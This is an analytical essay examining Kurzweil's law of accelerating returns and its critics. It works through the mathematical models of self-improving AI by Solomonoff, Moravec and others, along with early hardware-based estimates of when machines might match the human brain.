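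No single method can sustain the growth forever. Kurzweil calls a method a paradigm, and says that each one follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. In *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his essays, he recounts how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then they had transistors, which worked in a completely different way. Overall growth continues because a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens. If each method improved performance a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalled, five in succession would give a gain of a million billion over a century, and the transitions between them would be hard to see on a logarithmic graph. Fisher and Severini identify this distinction between a single technology and the whole succession as the point where Kurzweil goes beyond Vinge.

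The usual objection is that exponential growth stops when a resource runs out. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles until it consumes its fuel or blows the fuel apart. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that don't run out in this way. One is its own growing order, the better tools that each stage leaves behind. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, the changing conditions, markets and human ingenuity that keep producing new options. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but his models don't reach that limit in this century.

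Even if the resources last, a new method has to be ready when improvement in the old one levels off. Better tools can help people find that method only if one exists, and customers must also want it. Jets replaced propellers, but the speed record for a jet aircraft has stood since 1976, largely because few people will pay to go faster. Computing has had both new methods and willing buyers for over a century. Kurzweil's evidence that this will continue is that a new method has appeared all four times computing needed one.

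### Forty-nine machines

His main evidence is a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers, beginning with the equipment that tabulated the 1890 United States census. For each machine he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits. Kurzweil could therefore predict in 2001 that it would end by 2019 and still expect computing to go on improving, probably through circuits built in three dimensions from materials such as carbon nanotubes.

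Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Kurzweil found that computing power per dollar curved upwards on such a graph. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

The trend in computing price-performance is Kurzweil's best evidence. Price-performance is a real quantity that other people can check, and the trend holds across technologies that have little engineering in common. Shrinking transistors does not by itself explain the trend, because computers had already been improving for half a century before transistors.

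The graph is less good at showing how smooth the growth was. In a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2009), Kurzweil says that the Depression, the world wars and the Cold War left no visible mark on it. But if a war had set computing back five years when power was doubling every three, machines would have had about a third of the power they would otherwise have had. On a graph covering twelve powers of ten, that dip would be one twenty-fourth of the height, and the ordinary scatter between machines could hide it. The choice of famous machines also matters, since a computer often becomes famous for being unusually fast or cheap.

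The upward bend also depends on exact figures. In the same transcript, Kurzweil puts the gain over the previous century at a trillionfold, which is forty doublings. By the doubling times in his essay, about 21 of those had happened by 1966. That leaves 19 for the next 43 years, or one every 2.3 years, which would mean that growth had slowed slightly. He may have been rounding in conversation, but a trillionfold gain is compatible with ordinary exponential growth, and double exponential growth would produce a much larger total.

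### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that change will continue at its recent pace. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people learn from experience to expect a straight line. He cites the biochemists who, in 1990, had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubles every year, the job is finished in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly early.

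He applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. The rate of progress, which he also calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade, and the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. To get that figure, count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000 and brings 20 years of progress, the next brings 40, and the tenth runs at 1,024 times the rate and brings 10,240. In full:

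10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460.

This overstates the total, because the rate reaches the higher level only at the end of each decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is the area under a curve, (10 ÷ ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's other well-known conversion seems to use the same method. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines of molecular size were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at the current rate, but said it would take only 25 calendar years. Counting by end-of-decade rates gives exactly 25 (20 + 40 years of progress in the first two decades, then 40 more in five years at eight times the current rate), whereas smooth doubling gives 30. The 25 years, counted from the 2001 essay, end in 2026, and the molecular manufacturing machines under discussion don't exist.

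Whichever method one uses, half of the century's progress falls in its last decade. In *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, the first ninety years bring about 10,000 of the predicted 20,000 years of progress. About half of the prediction therefore depends on the trend holding in the 2090s, which nobody can check until then.

Bess makes Kurzweil's claim look sillier than it is by treating exponential growth as hyperbolic. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years and the same again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on, until after fifteen rounds the achievements of the twentieth century arrive in about eight hours, less than three decades from the start. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, however, the successive waits for twenty years' worth of progress are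 about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and each reduction is smaller than the last. The mistake is easy to make because Kurzweil's second figure is half his first.

A "year of progress" is harder to define. Kurzweil measures progress in paradigm shifts, which he said took only a few years each by 2001. If a shift took three years then and that time halves every decade, a shift will take about a day in 2100. He never says how to count these shifts, so two people couldn't independently measure the rate in a given decade and compare results.

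*How Much Progress?*, from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, calculates that Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress in a century requires growth of about 7 percent a year. At that rate progress doubles about every ten years, so each decade adds as much as all earlier time put together. If progress means the growth of knowledge or well-being, then people, oddly, would have made as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time used to be longer, and he does say that the acceleration is itself accelerating. The distant past would then count for more, but the ten-year doubling would describe only a recent stretch of history.

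Economists could use productivity as the measure instead. In a discussion on the economics site Econlib (2005), one contributor restated Kurzweil's claim as a prediction that if productivity grew by 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. This version can be tested, and it proved wrong, since productivity growth in the United States never came near 7 percent a year over either decade. Kurzweil didn't define progress as productivity, so this doesn't refute him, but he offers no comparable test of his own.

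The two rates in his theory also grow at very different speeds. Computing power per dollar doubles every year, so it grows a thousandfold in a decade, while the overall rate of progress only doubles in that time. On Kurzweil's figures, then, it takes a thousand times as much computing to make progress twice as fast. Inferring a general explosion of technology directly from the graph of 49 machines ignores this ratio.

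### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to show that acceleration is much older than computers. One axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

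Kurzweil could be accused of picking events to fit his trend. He responds by plotting fifteen lists of key events, from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Together they form a thicker band with the same slope. He also includes a version by the physicist Theodore Modis, who merged overlapping events into 28 "canonical milestones".

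That refutes the charge that Kurzweil rigged the list, though two of the fifteen are Modis's own. But all the compilers share a bias toward recent events, which they know in far more detail than earlier ones. The chart also treats every milestone as an equal step, though one of Modis's entries covers the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs, and another covers the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

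In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, found a different problem. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. But a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes is the mark of a power law, and Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits Modis's milestones almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year).

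The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829, two centuries before the end date, and one per millennium two thousand years before the end date. It becomes infinite in 2029, so these data imply a true mathematical singularity of the kind Kurzweil says his growth doesn't have. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil printed a textbook hyperbola a few pages after the chart and didn't notice that the two had the same shape.

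Kurzweil's own figures support Korotayev here. Kurzweil says that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000. The rate therefore rose perhaps fiftyfold, which is between five and six doublings in a thousand years, compared with the hundred there would have been if it had doubled every decade.

Korotayev believes the regularity is real, mainly because a second list gives nearly the same result. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled that list without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources, and his milestones fit a hyperbola that ends in 2027. Panov and Modis agree closely on both the name and the date of only one milestone.

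The match could also come from the way people choose milestones. Modis's list has three milestones in each of the periods from 100,000 to 10,000 years ago, 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, and 1,000 to 100 years ago. If someone picks about three events from each tenfold stretch of time, the gap between one event and the next will be roughly half the time from the first event to the present, which produces a hyperbola whatever the events are. Two scholars who disagree about which events mattered could still space them in the same way, because people everywhere remember less of the more distant past. Korotayev's excellent fit therefore can't show whether the pattern comes from a law of evolution or from how historians choose events.

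The two men who analysed the list most closely both expected a slowdown, although Kurzweil used the list to argue that change would keep accelerating. Korotayev thinks the end date more likely marks a turning point, after which change begins to slow. In the 2002 paper that introduced his milestones, Modis compared an exponential with an S-curve, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked.

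The chart also encourages readers to see history as moving toward an end point. Kurzweil calls a universe saturated with intelligence its "ultimate destiny". Bess objects that nobody inside history could confirm or refute such a claim, and that a species which came close to nuclear war in 1962 has no guaranteed destination. Kurzweil concedes that the Singularity will also amplify people's destructive tendencies, and that "its full story has not yet been written". This concession is hard to reconcile with an ultimate destiny, but one can accept the trends he describes without believing in that destiny.

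### Is the Singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of the singularity as a special moment in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium. An exponential curve on an ordinary graph seems to shoot up at the right-hand edge. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and the curve seems to shoot up at the new edge instead. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

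Kelly makes a related point about the milestones. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about thirty years before the present, and it pointed to a singularity in the present. A logarithmic scale of years before the present always produces this result, because it gives as much space to the period from ten years ago to one year ago as to the period from a thousand to a hundred years ago, and it never reaches zero.

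Kurzweil answered in May 2006, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He granted that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but said he had never meant a literal infinity. His comparison was to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are still finite. Smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took any interest, but when it grew from 10 million to 80 million, along a curve of the same shape, it changed ordinary life.

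Kelly is right that the curve itself has no special point, and Kurzweil is right that some points on it matter more than others. In a parable from the 2005 book, lily pads cover less than 1 percent of a lake when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The point at which they fill the lake matters because the lake has a definite size. Kurzweil therefore needs a similar threshold for technology, and a separate argument that crossing it changes everything. The same book says that technology is approaching the "knee of the curve", but Kurzweil can't rely on that phrase after his concession to Kelly.

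Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line can't be extended when the time axis is logarithmic. He meant the charts to show only that acceleration had occurred. That is a fair reply, but it means that the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen. He added that even on a graph with a linear time axis, a forecaster has to check that new paradigms are available and won't run out. The law therefore summarises past acceleration without guaranteeing that it will continue, and each forecast still depends on a survey of the technologies to come.

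Kelly also questions whether people are clever enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still can't build a mind better than its own. Kelly imagines three types of mind: one that can conceive of other minds but not build them, one that can build its equal, and one that can build a smarter mind that can do the same. People generally assume that humans are the third type. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees fall just short of what technology requires, partly because their thumbs pivot in the wrong place, and that people have already modelled and simulated parts of the brain. That work is evidence that people might one day copy a mind like their own, but it doesn't show that they can design a better one. A copy on faster hardware would at least be quicker.

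### The complexity brake

Kelly's doubt was about human ability in general. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific case in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might continue to improve, but argued that human-level AI also needs software, and that writing it requires a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They argued that progress towards this understanding is slowed by a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more elaborate, so further progress gets harder. Allen and Greaves also denied that the law of accelerating returns was a law like those of physics, because it described past behaviour and could stop holding.

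Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month and answered the last point with an analogy from physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the temperature and pressure of the whole gas are predictable. Technology might likewise be predictable overall, even though each project is uncertain. The analogy explains how this could happen, but physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, and Kurzweil has no equally secure way to derive the course of technology from the behaviour of inventors.

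He repeated an argument about the brain that he had used against Kelly. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he said holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. The finished brain is about a billion times more complicated than its design, he argued, because the same patterns recur with random variation. So researchers need to work out the patterns and can ignore most of the wiring.

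The genome does limit how much inherited design there is to discover, but we can't infer from its size how long the discovery will take. A short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, and these instructions work only inside a living cell that reads them, in a body that then spends years learning. Kurzweil's figure measures only the length of the instructions, so it leaves out what the cell, the body and learning contribute.

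The brake also applies only to people who need to understand the brain. Kurzweil thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling way to get the software, but not the only way. In 2001 he also described training large neural networks until they could read and model what they read. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but today's leading AI systems came much more from that kind of training than from a map of the brain, and engineers built them without first explaining how people think.

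### How Kurzweil differs from Vinge

Kurzweil quotes Vinge at length and uses his term "singularity", but for the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve rather than the real break Vinge expected. Change there looks like a break to people without enhancements, but the growth rates remain finite, and mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

Kurzweil also thinks people can say something about life after the Singularity. He had found this hard when he finished his first book, but by 2001 he believed that humans could think abstractly well enough to make meaningful statements about it, and he made many, on subjects including virtual reality, ageing and love. He has less reason than Vinge to apologise for speculating, because he expects the people who want to understand the change to become more intelligent as it happens.

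Vinge treated joining people to computers as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, whereas Kurzweil expects people and machines to become a single civilisation. He predicts that robots the size of blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside the neurons. The machine part of each mind will at least double in power every year, while the biological part stays as it is. If the two began as equals, the machine part would be a thousand times stronger after ten years and a million times stronger after twenty. Kurzweil says the result will still be human, because it grew out of human civilisation and because people have always tried to exceed their limits. At those ratios, though, the merged minds would be almost entirely machine, despite their human origins. He expects them to need only a trivial part of their powers to look after people who stay biological.

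Self-improving AI plays a smaller part in Kurzweil's account than in Vinge's. In the 2005 book, it appears well down a long list of principles, after faster computers, brain scanning and machines that can pass for human. Kurzweil uses it to answer the objection that acceleration must stop once progress becomes too fast for human inventors to keep up. If machines take over the inventing, he argues, the acceleration can continue. He includes an imaginary conversation in which Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, complains that machines designing their own successors sound like a runaway phenomenon, and Charles Darwin replies that this is basically what evolution is.

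Kurzweil may not be able to keep self-improvement in this supporting role. To explain the Singularity, he asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would make themselves more intelligent still, and once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress, nearly 900,000 times the pace of 2000. A rate that doubles every decade will be only 32 times the pace of 2000 by mid-century, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity, and won't reach 900,000 times until almost 2200. He can bring the date forward by letting the doubling time shrink, but his figure of 20,000 years doesn't include that. If self-improving minds shrink the doubling time, they are a cause of the Singularity after all, much as Vinge said.

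## What the equations of self-improvement imply

If better machines bring the next improvement sooner, the outcome depends on how much sooner. Several futurists modelled this with equations. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, published a model in 1985. Hans Moravec wrote two sets of equations, in 1999 and 2003, and Kurzweil published a model in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this literature little known. Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil all described the same loop, in which computers help to make better computers. Their results range from ordinary exponential growth to infinity within a few years, and most of the difference comes from one assumption.

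### Kurzweil's first model

In a sidebar to his 2001 essay, Kurzweil used V for the computing power that a unit of money buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. If dW/dt stands for the rate at which W changes, and a single number k absorbs the constants, then

dW/dt = kW.

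Knowledge and computing power therefore each grow by a constant percentage every year. With k = 0.35, both double about every two years. In the model, computers help to design computers, but this loop by itself produces only exponential growth.

Kurzweil's data seemed to show the doubling time falling from three years to one, so he needed something more. He added spending on computation, which he assumed was growing exponentially too, and made the growth of knowledge proportional to spending multiplied by V. If spending grows at a rate b, the equation becomes

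dW/dt = k·e^(bt)·W.

Kurzweil's printed solution, apart from some constants, is (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t). He called it a double exponential, but it is a constant raised to a multiple of t squared, C3^(C6·C7·t²), because raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents. For example, (2^3)^3 is 2^9, or 512, whereas 2^(3^3) is 2^27, or about 134 million.

Kurzweil's assumptions lead to a different formula. If W0 is the starting value and exp(y) means e^y, the solution is

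W = W0·exp((k/b)(e^(bt) − 1)).

This is a true double exponential. Its growth rate rises by the same percentage every year, whereas in the printed formula it rises by the same amount. If spending grows at b = 0.1, the growth rate of knowledge rises about twentyfold between year 10 and year 40, but only quadruples in the printed formula. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeated both the squared exponent and the label "double exponential". The slip doesn't affect Kurzweil's conclusion, because his assumptions do give the kind of growth he claimed.

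The extra acceleration in Kurzweil's equation comes entirely from increased spending, not from cleverer machines. With k = 0.35 and constant spending, knowledge grows about 1,100-fold in twenty years. With spending growing at a rate of b = 0.1, it grows about five billion-fold. When Kurzweil described his law in words, he said that people invest more in computing because it has become more cost-effective. In the equation, however, spending rises on a fixed schedule and would keep rising even if computers stopped improving.

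Sandberg asked why spending shouldn't depend on knowledge instead. He pointed out that any positive feedback of that kind would give the model a finite-time singularity. For example, if spending is proportional to W, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W squared. With k = 0.35 and W starting at 1, knowledge becomes infinite in just under three years. Kurzweil's model stays finite only because spending in it doesn't depend on knowledge.

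### Two models that reach infinity

Two years before Kurzweil's essay, Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumed a stronger link between knowledge and computing power. In its model, each new piece of knowledge multiplies a computer's speed, so that V = exp(W). For example, a new algorithm might halve the work a problem requires, a better computer design might get twice the computation out of the same circuits, and better manufacturing might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as effective. Kurzweil also noticed that the effects of innovations multiply, so he called his own linear assumption conservative.

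Moravec chose units that removed the constants. If a fixed number of people work at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and speed, V, grows as e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero. Speed is 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite at t = 0.

The two models are easier to compare with W eliminated, because nobody can measure the world's knowledge. Without the spending term, Kurzweil's model reduces to dV/dt proportional to V, and Moravec's to dV/dt = V². Doubling the computer's speed leaves the percentage growth rate unchanged in Kurzweil's model but doubles it in Moravec's. Equations that differ only in the exponent on V can therefore produce either Kurzweil's smooth curve or one that becomes infinite on a definite date.

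Moravec thought the most realistic model was one in which people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. Speed still becomes infinite at t = 0, but with very little warning. If human researchers alone would double computer speed every two years, then speed is less than 1 percent above that trend fourteen years before the singularity, about 16 percent above it just under six years before, and 58 percent above it just under three years before.

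Solomonoff had arrived at an exponent of 2 well before Moravec. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used c for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Yearly spending R adds machine researchers, and the community improves x by a percentage proportional to its own size:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

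He set A at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

In Solomonoff's model, the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. He found that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore adds only about seventeen years. Spending stays constant throughout, so the acceleration comes from the machine researchers, whereas in Kurzweil's model it came from a growing budget.

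Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He thought ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. They would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. If people spent $10 million a year from that point on, the equations would reach infinity in about eleven years. Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high," but he thought it very likely that the computer science community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

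Even that is too confident. In Solomonoff's equation, the community has grown only tenfold after almost ten years, and it reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks, which would mean designing and manufacturing a new generation of chips in that time. Solomonoff himself warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down as the infinite point approaches, and his hundredfold community lies very close to that point.

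Both models also assume that steady research produces steady percentage gains. Moravec inferred this from Moore's law by assuming that a constant number of people had been at work. But as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour. Suppose that accumulated research doubled every four years while speed doubled every two. Each doubling of research then quadrupled speed, which gives V = W² rather than V = exp(W). If research had doubled as fast as speed, then V = W, and computers doing the research would produce only exponential growth. The relationship between research and speed therefore has to be measured, and economists have since tried to estimate it.

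### The border between the two outcomes

Moravec called his own assumption, V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and because searching through a growing body of knowledge takes computing power. He tried weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W), and still got a singularity. He got one even with V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. Only V = W gave plain exponential growth.

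In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the border between growth that becomes infinite in a finite time and growth that does not. He started x at 1 and made its growth rate a power of x. With an exponent of 2, x becomes infinite at time 1. With 1.1 this happens at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. The date gets later as the exponent approaches 1, and disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

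Each doubling takes half as long as the one before when the exponent is 2, and about 99.3 percent as long when it is 1.01. In both cases the doubling times add up to a finite total, so both curves are hyperbolic.

Moravec then found a curve that lies between the two kinds of growth:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x).

The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), with x = 1 at time 0, has the solution x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that never becomes infinite. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n of some fixed time, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... eventually passes any number, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. But if the factor (1 + log x) is squared, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., which add up to a finite total, and x becomes infinite at time 1.

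Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He corrected the solution to his spending model and then tried to derive double exponential growth without that model. He showed that when dW/dt = W^a, any a above 1 leads to a singularity, and that a higher a makes it come sooner. He rejected these cases because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and because the trends so far matched a double exponential. A blog post, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), remarks that he "promptly dismisses" the hyperbolic results he had just derived.

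Kurzweil's argument from finite resources rules out infinity, but it gives no reason to prefer a double exponential, which also outgrows any finite supply. In Moravec's units, a growth rate of x(1 + log x) takes x past 1 followed by a hundred zeros at time 5.4, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a growth rate of x^1.1, x is only about 2,600 by then, and it becomes infinite at time 10. Growth along the curve Kurzweil accepted would therefore exhaust the available matter first. Sandberg found that economists had restricted their models for much the same reason, and he objected that a model can describe the present well without holding forever.

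Kurzweil settled on dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is Moravec's borderline equation in different letters. He justified the logarithm with an argument about the value of a network. If the internet doubles in size, he argued, it serves twice as many people but becomes only slightly more useful to each of them, so its total value grows like n log n for n users. Going from one million users to two million would then multiply the value by 2.1, compared with four under the better-known n² rule.

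This may be right about networks, but Kurzweil doesn't explain why knowledge should grow at a rate proportional to a network's value. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he first says that the analysis points to a logarithm and then brings in the network to justify it, so the formula seems to have come before the reason. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more direct justification. If each AI researcher learns a little from all the others, each one's contribution could rise with the logarithm of their number. Ord still considers the borderline case narrow, since any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

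### A worked example

Let x be the ability of an AI system, starting at 1, and suppose that

dx/dt = 0.35·x^a, with time in years.

The exponent a measures how much the system's ability helps it improve further. As the system improves, its percentage growth rate falls if a is below 1 and rises if a is above 1.

| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
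| 1 year | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 years | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 | – |
| 10 years | 7.6 | 33 | – | – |
| Infinite after | never | never | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

After six months, the highest and lowest of the four values differ by less than 3 percent. Less than two and a half years later, one has reached infinity, while the slowest-growing has little more than doubled.

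A forecaster would be in a worse position than the table suggests, because the constant 0.35 would also be unknown. Suppose all anyone knows is that x doubled in two years. Each of the four equations can fit that fact with a suitable constant. The only other evidence is how x grew in between, and its value after one year would be 1.46, 1.41, 1.37 or 1.33 for a = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. The forecasts differ much more. With a = 0.5, x is about 9 after ten years, and with a = 1 it is 32. With a = 1.5 it becomes infinite after 6.8 years, and with a = 2 after four. To distinguish exponential growth (a = 1) from growth with a = 1.5, the forecaster would have to measure ability to within about 3 percent, and existing measures of machine intelligence are much rougher than that.

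Waiting for more data makes the curves easier to tell apart, but it uses up the time available. In the table's a = 1.5 case, x has grown elevenfold after four years, compared with fourfold for the exponential. The two would be hard to confuse at that point, but only 1.7 years remain before x becomes infinite.

Longer records can at least rule out some curves. In a Santa Fe Institute paper, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a plain exponential in all six, but that still leaves the choice between a double exponential and a hyperbola. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes current exponential trends as "fully consistent" with its own model. They may well be, but they are also consistent with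 models that never become infinite, so they are weak support for this one.

A rising growth rate isn't proof of an approaching singularity either. Ord gives the example of an AI system whose ability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, ability would follow exp(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Kurzweil printed a formula of this kind by mistake in 2001. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can show whether ability will become infinite at a finite date without an assumption about the rest of the curve, because the answer depends on the sum of all the waiting times, including those still to come.

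### What infinity means in a model

When x approaches infinity in one of these equations, the equation no longer describes the world. In the a = 2 case, x reaches 1,000 about one day before it becomes infinite, and a million about ninety seconds before. To follow the curve, the system would have to improve itself a thousandfold between those two moments, and complete any experiments or new hardware this required in the same time. Something the equation leaves out would slow the system down before then.

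Sandberg compares this with gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, which mark the theories' limits without making them useless elsewhere. A hyperbola could likewise fit the growth of machine intelligence over a very large range and then fail when some limit took effect.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defines a singularity strictly, as an infinite change in some observable quantity in a finite time. He thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent one, but argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation of a singularity. Engineering difficulties could stop the process long before then.

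A few measures can become infinite without anything strange happening. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right makes about one mistake per hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right makes about one per thousand. If a system reaches 100 percent, the average time between its mistakes is infinite, but it has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord warns that a measure like this could go to infinity while the system still lacked other abilities that people have.

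The most likely obstacle for the abilities that would drive an explosion may be the time needed to complete one round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time. Differential equations leave this time out, because in them the benefits of every small gain feed back instantly. Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's version of Solomonoff's argument, which has explicit rounds. In this version, computer speed doubles after two years of research, so researchers running on the faster machines need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, but only if a round can eventually take less than a second.

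If every round of self-improvement must take at least some minimum time, there can be no singularity, however large the gain from each round. Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take almost four years. The sixth would take only about three weeks without the limit, but now it must take a month, as must every doubling after it. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no date at which speed becomes infinite, but speed still increases about four thousand times a year until some other limit stops it.

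## How the dates were calculated and how they have fared

Solomonoff could attach calendar years to his equations only because he had guessed what brain-like hardware cost in 1985. Most dated forecasts of machine intelligence from the next two decades depend on a similar guess. The forecaster estimates how many operations a brain performs each second, projects the falling price of computing to find the year when that much power will cost as little as a personal computer, and assumes that the software will be ready at about the same time. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several estimates of the brain's power and expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

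### The power of a brain

Moravec worked on the first number for a quarter of a century. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated the brain's rate at about a trillion a second, a million times more than the computers in AI laboratories could manage. His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that electronics could close this gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he had pictured an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody funded one, and AI researchers were still using machines of the same speed in the mid-1980s.

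In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec started again from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function engineers understood best. From this he estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second, a speed he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out a revised version. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

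1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 trillion, or 10^14. Moravec expected $1,000 machines to reach this in the 2020s. In the earlier book he had scaled up by the number of neurons. This time he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and that choice alone made the answer ten times bigger.

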